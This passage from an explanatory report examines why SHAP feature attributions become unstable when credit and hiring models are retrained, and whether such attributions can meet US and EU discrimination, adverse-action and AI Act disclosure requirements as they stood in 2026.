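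One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count, and it may consist of two features that hardly matter. A dataset with many features also has many more chances to contain such a pair. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative figure, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair just over the 10% limit. But errors occur in the other direction too. If the true share of reversals is 5%, a pair still has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable, and among 20 independent pairs of this kind, at least one would appear unstable 79% of the time. In a separate test, they counted unstable pairs within each dataset, and the proportions were lower:

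| Dataset | Feature pairs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 7,875 | 2,975 (38%) |
| German credit | 190 | 47 (25%) |
| Census income | 91 | 10 (11%) |
| California housing | 28 | 1 (4%) |

In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their importance ranking flipped 48% of the time across 50 models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. Part of the instability came from the data, since each model had its own split into training and test sets. When the researchers used one fixed split, unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. When they also turned off the random sampling of rows and columns during training, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

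They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% had a different main reason for refusal depending on the model. This matters where the law requires lenders to give reasons. But the figure seems to include anyone whose main reason differed under even one of the 25 models. When only one model differs from the rest, two models picked at random would give different main reasons only 8% of the time, so the chance that one retraining changes an applicant's main reason is probably well below 43.2%.

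Real lending data gave the opposite result. Among 32,581 loans from LendingClub, three pairs of features were correlated at 0.5 or more, and none was unstable. The strongest correlation, 0.86, was between age and length of credit history, but age contributed about three times as much, so an auditor would get the same order after practically every retraining. Order was also mostly stable in a simulation of typical credit data, where income and the ratio of debt to income had a correlation of 0.99 but switched places only 8% of the time. The paper's introduction uses this pair as its example of a coin toss.

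### Two tables that disagree

How different must two correlated features be before their order settles down? Caraker and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on two features with a correlation of 0.9, and varied the difference between their effects. They report the results in two tables:

| Difference between the two effects | Flip rate, first table | Flip rate, second table |
|---|---|---|
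| 0 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 47.9% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The paper presents the second table as a finer version of the first, but it covers the same seven differences and contradicts the first table at four of them. The paper concludes from the first table that one feature must have nearly twice the effect of the other before the ranking is reliable, but from the second that instability disappears suddenly at a difference of 0.2. A similar conflict appears at a correlation of 0.95 and a difference of 1.0, where one table gives a flip rate of 27% and another gives zero.

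Both tables support the pattern that rankings are unstable when effects are equal and stable when they differ greatly. Neither table gives an auditor a usable cut-off, so it is safer to retrain the audited model several times and measure the flip rate directly.

The paper also uses these simulations to argue that switching to conditional SHAP doesn't help. But the simulations don't test conditional SHAP, because the software ran SHAP in its interventional mode, as the paper notes. The paper does prove a theorem about conditional SHAP for features with equal effects and symmetric causal roles. The proof starts from a model that gives the two features unequal attributions. Conditional SHAP always gives exact copies equal attributions, so the proof doesn't apply to our lender's two features.

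### This model or the training process?

An auditor might want to know what the deployed model does, or what the lender's training process tends to produce. If retraining produces an equally accurate model with different attributions, that undermines only conclusions about the training process. If the lender has deployed the postcode formula, the interventional attribution of income is zero for everyone, regardless of what other models the lender could have trained.

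Caraker and colleagues recognise this distinction and say that their theorem describes the Rashomon set, not a single deployed model. Elsewhere they overlook it, for example when they say that an audit's finding reflects the random seed and not how much the model really uses the protected attribute. If a new seed moves the weight from postcode to income, then the model's actual reliance has changed, and the attributions correctly reflect that. (Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, does limit what an attribution can show about a single fixed model.)

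In another experiment, they found that attributions vary much less when the model is fixed. They trained one neural network on the breast cancer data and recomputed its SHAP values 20 times, each time using a different random sample of 50 people to represent the population. With these samples, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 4% for samples of 200 people. When they retrained the network each time, 87% were unstable.

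The deployed formula also affects people who aren't in the records yet. Suppose someone with a high income and no steady job applies from a poorer part of the city. The income lender scores this person 0.6 and approves the loan, while the postcode lender scores them 0.2 and refuses it. No fairness measure calculated from past applicants could have revealed this difference, but interventional SHAP or a query test on the deployed model would.

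A finding about one model no longer applies once the lender replaces it. A lender that retrains every month could pass an audit with a model that uses the income formula and, a few weeks later, be using one that relies on postcode. An auditor who can't access the deployed model and trains a copy on the same data learns only about the training process. Showing that the copy relies on postcode doesn't establish that the lender's model does. Researchers who report the "key predictors" of a disease or of loan default from one model face the same problem.

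### Averaging over models

To draw conclusions about the training process, Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them, and reporting a tie when the data can't separate two features. The resulting ranking is more stable but no longer total, because tied features are left unordered. In one simulation, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate among features with a correlation of 0.9 from 19% to 4%.

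Sometimes 25 models aren't enough. For the two measurements of cell size in the breast cancer data, averages of ten models flipped about as often as single models, and averages of 25 still flipped 30% of the time. The reported rate for averages of 50 was zero. But the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was probably only one such average to calculate. Their formula for the number of models needed is

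M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between the two features' average attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For this pair it gives about 120 models for a flip rate of 5%.

The paper divides the average difference between two features' attributions by its standard error and reports the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. If the result is 1.96 or higher, the order of the two average attributions is reliable. The paper also treats the order as reliable in single models, which doesn't follow. By the paper's formula, if a pair just reaches 1.96 with 25 models, about 35% of individual models put the two features in the opposite order.

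Average attributions can also fail to match any of the models. Suppose half of our lender's retrained models use income but not postcode, and the other half use postcode but not income. The averages are then 0.10 each for income, postcode and the job, a three-way tie. But in every model, either income or postcode counts twice as much as the job, and the other doesn't count at all. If the lender has deployed the postcode formula, a report based on the averages would hide that the model ignores income.

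Caraker and colleagues say that the order within a group of interchangeable features would change with retraining anyway. That justifies leaving the order out of a description of the training process, but it is still a fact about the deployed model. They do suggest reporting a specific model's SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning, when people need to understand that model.

They also suggest reporting a total for each group of correlated features, which works well for our lender. Income and postcode together have an attribution gap of 0.20 for every w. If the auditor adds their attributions before taking absolute values, the mean is also 0.20, twice that of the job. Taking absolute values first gives a total of 0.20 only when neither weight is negative, and at w = 0.6 the total rises to 0.40.

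### What all the good models have in common

An auditor can look for the extremes instead of averaging. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among people and dividing the prediction error after shuffling by the error before. A result of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means the error doubles. The paper then finds the lowest and highest values among all models in the Rashomon set. If the highest value is low, no model in the set relies much on the feature, and if the lowest is high, they all rely on it heavily.

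For our lender, with mean squared error as the measure, we get:

| Shuffled feature | Income lender | Even split | Postcode lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Postcode | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Income and postcode together | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Job | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If w lies between 0 and 0.4, reliance on income ranges from 1.0 to 1.4, and so does reliance on postcode. An auditor can conclude that a good model must use income, postcode or both. The range depends on which models the auditor allows. Without a limit on w, reliance on income has no upper bound, because a negative weight on postcode can cancel a positive weight on income, however large.

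A common alternative is to retrain without a feature and see how much accuracy falls. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* points out that this compares two models and so doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature. If the income lender retrained without income, the new model would use postcode instead and accuracy wouldn't fall, even though the original model used income heavily.

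The authors couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they considered a broad class of models that predict its scores fairly accurately, and found the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among them. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This is more cautious than training one imitation and using its attribution for race, as Jain and colleagues did. The bounds can hold for COMPAS even if it isn't in the class, as long as some accurate model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. The missing questionnaire answers make this hard to check. A factor can also contribute to a disparity without being dominant.

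*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to rankings. It keeps a statement such as "income matters more than job" only if the statement holds in every model whose error is below a chosen limit. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features are unranked.

A simulation shows how the partial order differs from averaging attributions across models. The first two features are interchangeable, a third matters less and a fourth has no effect. Four of the five neural networks ranked the second feature above the first, and so did the average attributions. That ranking was spurious because the two are interchangeable, and the one network that disagreed had the second-lowest test error. The partial order leaves these two features unranked and puts both above the third. It omits the fourth because the networks disagreed about the sign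 of its attribution.

Laberge and colleagues prove that every order they keep also appears in the averaged rankings, provided that all the averaged models are within the error limit. Partial orders are also useful to an auditor because everything in them is true of the deployed model if that model is within the limit. Averaged rankings may not be true of the deployed model, as the three-way tie showed.

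Keeping only the statements on which all good models agree may leave few statements. In an experiment on house prices, models counted as good if their error was at most $200 above the best model's, for houses that cost between about $50,000 and $500,000. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage clearly lowered the best model's predicted price, but other good models disagreed about the sign of this effect, so the partial order omits it. Strongly correlated features, which were expected to cause even more disagreement, had already been removed. For our lender, if w can be anything from 0 to 0.4, the models don't all agree on how to rank any two features. If income and postcode are treated as a single feature, the models do agree that the two together matter more than the job.

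Both methods also need a way to search the whole Rashomon set. Exact methods exist for some kinds of model, including linear ones, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* calls the calculation for neural networks an open problem. Retraining with new seeds may explore only a small part of the set. In a preliminary test on a language model, Caraker and colleagues found that 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had an unstable order across five fine-tuned copies, compared with 88% across ten copies with random noise added to their weights. They used attention weights, not SHAP values. So even if a few dozen retrained models agree, an auditor can't assume that every good model does.

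### Choosing the fairest of several models

If several models are about equally accurate, a company could try to pick the fairest by choosing the one with the smallest attributions on protected attributes or proxies. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* tested this with hate-speech detectors. The researchers measured unfairness by replacing words that indicate one group with words that indicate another and recording how much the model's confidence changed.

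Within a single model, attributions were useful because the best methods gave larger attributions to group-related words in the predictions that changed most when researchers swapped the group. In one test, the researchers took 4,000 predictions by a language model and flagged the half with the largest attributions on these words. Swapping the group changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.1 in the other half.

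Comparing models worked much less well. The candidates included seven versions of the language model BERT, one with standard training and six with different corrections for bias. On comments about race, their accuracy ranged from 77% to 79%. The researchers ranked the candidates by their average attribution on group-related words in a validation set, then compared the ranking with the models' unfairness on separate test data. Some attribution methods did well for some kinds of bias, but none consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping those words in the validation set and measuring the change.

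Measuring unfairness directly on the validation set perfectly ranked four ways of prompting another language model. Four candidates are limited evidence, and this approach had an advantage because it used the same measure as the final test. But an auditor has the same advantage, and direct measurement often took less computation than attributions. For differences between groups in accuracy or error rates, neither method ranked the models better than chance.

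The researchers suggest that attributions failed across models because correcting a model for bias can change both its behaviour and its attributions, so the same number may mean different things in different models. Comparing attributions can therefore mislead. In our lending example, choosing the smaller postcode attribution would favour the income lender over the postcode lender, although the two formulas give the same decision for every applicant on record.

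## Can attributions supply what discrimination and disclosure laws ask for?

The income lender and the postcode lender refuse the same people on record, so a law about unequal outcomes treats them alike. A law that requires reasons for a refusal does not, because one lender's true reason is income and the other's is postcode. The usefulness of an attribution as evidence therefore depends on the legal question. This is how the main laws stood in December 2026:

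| Law | Legal question | Fairness measure or explanation method named? | Possible use of an attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law on discrimination | Did the lender treat someone differently because of a protected attribute? | Neither | Shows whether the formula uses the attribute |
| US housing law and some state laws | Does a policy have an unequal effect without justification? | Neither | Suggests which input to examine |
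| New York City's hiring-audit law | How do groups' selection rates compare? | A measure: the impact ratio | None in the required figures |
| US credit law on refusals | What were the principal reasons? | No required method, but two accepted examples | Can select the reasons |
| EU data protection law | How did an automated system use this person's data? | Neither | Supplements a description of the decision |
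| EU AI Act, Article 86 | What part did the AI system play in this decision? | Neither | Helps to identify the main elements |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Can the organisation using the system interpret its output? | Neither | Can form part of the instructions |

### Different treatment

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. The main federal law in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which is implemented by Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes those rules for most lenders, changed them in 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't count old age against anyone, but it may not use any other protected attribute as a variable.

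If our two groups are races or sexes, this rules out the lender that subtracts 0.2 from group 1's scores and the lender that gives a steady job more weight in group 1. It also rules out the decision rule that equalizes error rates, because that rule sets a different threshold for each group. An auditor can detect all of this without attributions, by reading the formula or, if that isn't possible, by using a query test.

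An applicant ran such a test on real hiring software. Barach mentions *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the first case over automated rejection that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled. According to the agency's complaint, the software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. One rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and was offered an interview.

Attributions can support a claim of this kind if they come from interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP assigns credit to group membership even for the original lender, which could lead a court to think the lender had scored people by group.

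Proxies are harder to assess because the CFPB's new commentary covers neutral criteria only when they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. An attribution gap of 0.20 on postcode shows how the formula produces the difference in scores, but not why the lender uses postcode. The gap would be the same whether the lender chose postcode to keep out group 0 or the model came to use postcode because of a random seed. Internal documents, testimony and records of the alternatives the lender considered are better evidence of intention. Some lenders asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts.

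### Unequal effect

A policy that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the US Supreme Court established for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Regulation B's commentary used to apply the doctrine to credit. A lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender's defence was that the practice met a legitimate business need that no practice with less unequal effects could meet as well.

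The CFPB deleted that passage in April 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for this "effects test". According to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the change took effect on 21 July 2026.

The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the credit act. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under laws that refer to the effects of an action, and the CFPB finds no such language in the act. Opponents pointed to the act's legislative history, in which Congress said that courts could look at effects and should use *Griggs* as a guide. They also argued that the doctrine matters especially for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that intentionally using proxies remains unlawful and that disparate-impact liability might discourage lenders from using AI to expand credit.

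That reply doesn't address the point about proof. A model can learn a proxy during training without anyone intending it, and the new commentary doesn't cover that case.

The rule may not survive. Two organisations challenged it in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), and a separate case is pending in the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have said that it does, with little analysis, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

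Other laws still cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the federal Fair Housing Act does, so mortgage lenders still face such claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, and notes that state laws, such as New Jersey's, are unaffected. The same formula could therefore be open to challenge when used for mortgages but not for personal loans.

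Where the doctrine applies, our lender's case would turn on these points:

- **Effect:** The lender approves 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1, a ratio of 0.33. US agencies have long used a ratio below 0.80, the "four-fifths rule", as a sign of adverse impact in hiring.
- **Justification:** Income predicts repayment, and the scores are accurate in both groups.
- **Alternatives:** Scoring applicants on their jobs alone would equalize the groups' scores but raise the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.24. A court would have to decide whether that model serves the lender's need as well.

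The attribution gap helps with the first point because it directs the auditor to income. It is much less useful for finding alternatives, because a retrained model can replace income with another input, such as home ownership. Switching from the postcode formula to the income formula would not reduce the unequal effect. To find a less discriminatory model, the auditor has to train other models and compare their outcomes.

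### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 does specify a measure. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates need an independent bias audit every year, which reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

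If our lender's formula scored job candidates, both methods would give group 0 an impact ratio of 0.33, regardless of how the weight was split between income and postcode.

The New York law requires selection rates and impact ratios, which are aggregate statistics. This conflicts with Barach's claim that current audit rules demand evidence about individual decisions, "not merely an aggregate statistic". Barach is right that an employer with a poor ratio will want to know which decisions and inputs produced it, and attributions could help with that as an addition to the audit. The law sets no pass mark, so the "failing audit" Barach describes must come from a different standard, such as the four-fifths rule.

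A decision rule with a good ratio can still be unlawful in another way. The rule that equalizes our lender's error rates approves 31.25% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1, which gives a ratio of 0.83 and passes the four-fifths rule. But it uses separate thresholds for the two groups, and federal employment law bans different cut-off scores by race or sex. A query test on group membership will detect the separate thresholds, which an auditor who checks only the ratio will miss.

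### Reasons for refusing credit

Attributions come closest to meeting a legal requirement when a US lender refuses credit. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The 2026 amendments did not change this section.

Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The commentary doesn't require any one method for choosing them, but describes two that are acceptable for scoring systems. Both compare an applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken over either all applicants or only those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

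An applicant to our original lender with a low income and no steady job scores 0.2. The applicants just above the pass mark of 0.5 score 0.6, and all of them have a high income and no steady job.

| Comparison group | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on job | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.2 | 0.1 | Income, then job |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 0.4 | 0 | Income only |

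For an additive formula, these shortfalls are interventional SHAP values with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in their baseline. The commentary therefore accepted a simple kind of attribution long before anyone called it SHAP. Both methods rank income first, but only the first method gives the lack of a steady job as a reason. A steady job would have raised this applicant's score to 0.4, which is still not enough for approval.

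The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, which offers some legal support for using SHAP on more complicated models. When inputs interact, however, there are no separate points for each factor, so it is unclear what SHAP's results should be similar to. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that SHAP can't reliably show which way to change an input is less of a problem here than it would be if the notice had to give advice.

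Interventional SHAP also better fits the requirement to describe the factors actually scored, because it would correctly attribute the postcode lender's scores to postcode. Conditional SHAP, or attributions computed from an imitation of the model, could attribute them to an input the lender never scored.

Caraker and colleagues object instead that if retraining changes whether income or the debt-to-income ratio ranks higher, the notice changes "based solely on the training randomness". The unstable reasons in their simulated loan data are grounds to question the lender's choice of model, but they don't make a notice false, because the applicant is entitled to the reasons for this refusal, and the model the lender used produced it.

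For customer-facing decisions in Europe, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models. If a US lender with the postcode formula did the same, the average might rank income first because most of the other models used it. The lender's notice would then give income as a reason, even though it played no part in the decision.

### FinRegLab's test of explanation tools

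*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, published in 2022 and updated in 2023, is the best-known test of whether software can meet these lending requirements. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked on it with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. They examined tools from seven companies along with open-source methods, including SHAP and LIME. The tools had to explain models ranging from logistic regressions to boosted trees and neural networks, all of which predicted default from credit bureau data.

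To test reasons for refusal, the researchers changed the features that a tool had identified and compared the resulting change in predicted risk with the change from altering random features. Some tools identified features that mattered much more than random ones, even in complex models. But tools could disagree about the same applicant, and no tool was best at everything.

This test suits the duty to give reasons, because it checks whether a tool describes the model that made the decision. But, like Chen and colleagues' experiment on LendingClub loans, it favours methods that measure the effect of changing inputs. It also can't show that a regulator would accept the resulting notice.

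FinRegLab's results on disparities were less favourable to attributions. Removing the features that seemed to drive a disparity was generally a poor way to find a fairer model. Automated searches over many possible models found better combinations of accuracy and fairness.

Van den Bulck and colleagues later found errors in written explanations, so a lender that uses a language model to write its notices has to check the final text as well as the attributions behind it.

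### Explaining decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

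The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so providing a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

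The Court's suggestion amounts to a query test, though the Court did not prescribe a method. For the applicant who scored 0.2, the test would show that a high income would have led to approval, but a steady job alone would not. SHAP values of −0.2 for income and −0.1 for the job don't contain this information. They could help explain the score, but a lender that provides only these values would risk not complying with the law.

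Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, and applies even if a person makes the final decision. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An attribution might identify some of those elements, but it can't show how a human decision-maker used the score.

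We think a refused applicant would have difficulty relying on this right, set out in Article 86, before December 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed nearly all of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for fully automated decisions, the data protection rules remain the safer basis.

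The July amendments did make it easier to measure bias. Comparing outcomes or attributions between groups requires data on group membership, and EU law tightly restricts the use of data on race, religion or health. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls the detection and correction of bias "a substantial public interest". It extends an exception that already covered developers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may process this sensitive data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not before. The amendment does not specify what to measure, so an auditor could use the data to calculate approval rates, error rates or attribution gaps.

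### Does Article 13 require disclosure of unstable attributions?

Article 13 of the AI Act concerns the organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers), not the people affected. The developer (provider) must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover known risks. The July amendments did not change the wording of Article 13 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

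Caraker and colleagues argue that these instructions must disclose unstable attributions. They say their theorem makes the instability "a mathematical certainty", and therefore a known circumstance that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. They conclude that any provider whose model has correlated features is potentially non-compliant if it doesn't disclose the instability. They also recommend that importers reject systems that are explained by a single model's SHAP values and lack this disclosure. They present all this as their own interpretation, which no regulator has reviewed.

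The text of Article 13 supports a much narrower conclusion. The cited paragraph, 3(b)(ii), concerns circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Risks to fundamental rights are mentioned in point (iii), which covers circumstances related to the system's intended use or foreseeable misuse. Retraining can reorder the features in a ranking while the deployed system keeps giving the same scores. If the deployer never sees or uses the ranking, it is hard to identify a risk that arises from using the system.

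The mathematical argument is also too broad. Correlated features can have stable rankings, as they did in Caraker and colleagues' own test on LendingClub data. A provider with similar data would have no instability to disclose for those features. In addition, no provider of an Annex III system can breach Article 13 before December 2027. The European Union also acknowledges delays to the technical standards that would help providers comply, so there is little official detail to check the argument against.

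The argument is stronger for a provider that supplies feature rankings with its system, retrains the model regularly and knows that deployers use the rankings to justify decisions. A bank might read in January that income matters most, repeat this to applicants and regulators, and still say so in March, when the retrained model relies on postcode. The provider could foresee that mistake. Article 13 also requires instructions, where applicable, on the system's capacity to explain its output and how to interpret that output. We think a warning would belong in those instructions, with measured flip rates and a statement of which model the ranking describes.

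Such a provider should also disclose that retraining can change decisions about new applicants, such as a high earner who lives in a poorer part of the city. A changed decision affects the applicant directly, even if nobody computes an attribution, so it fits the wording about risks to fundamental rights better than an unstable ranking does.
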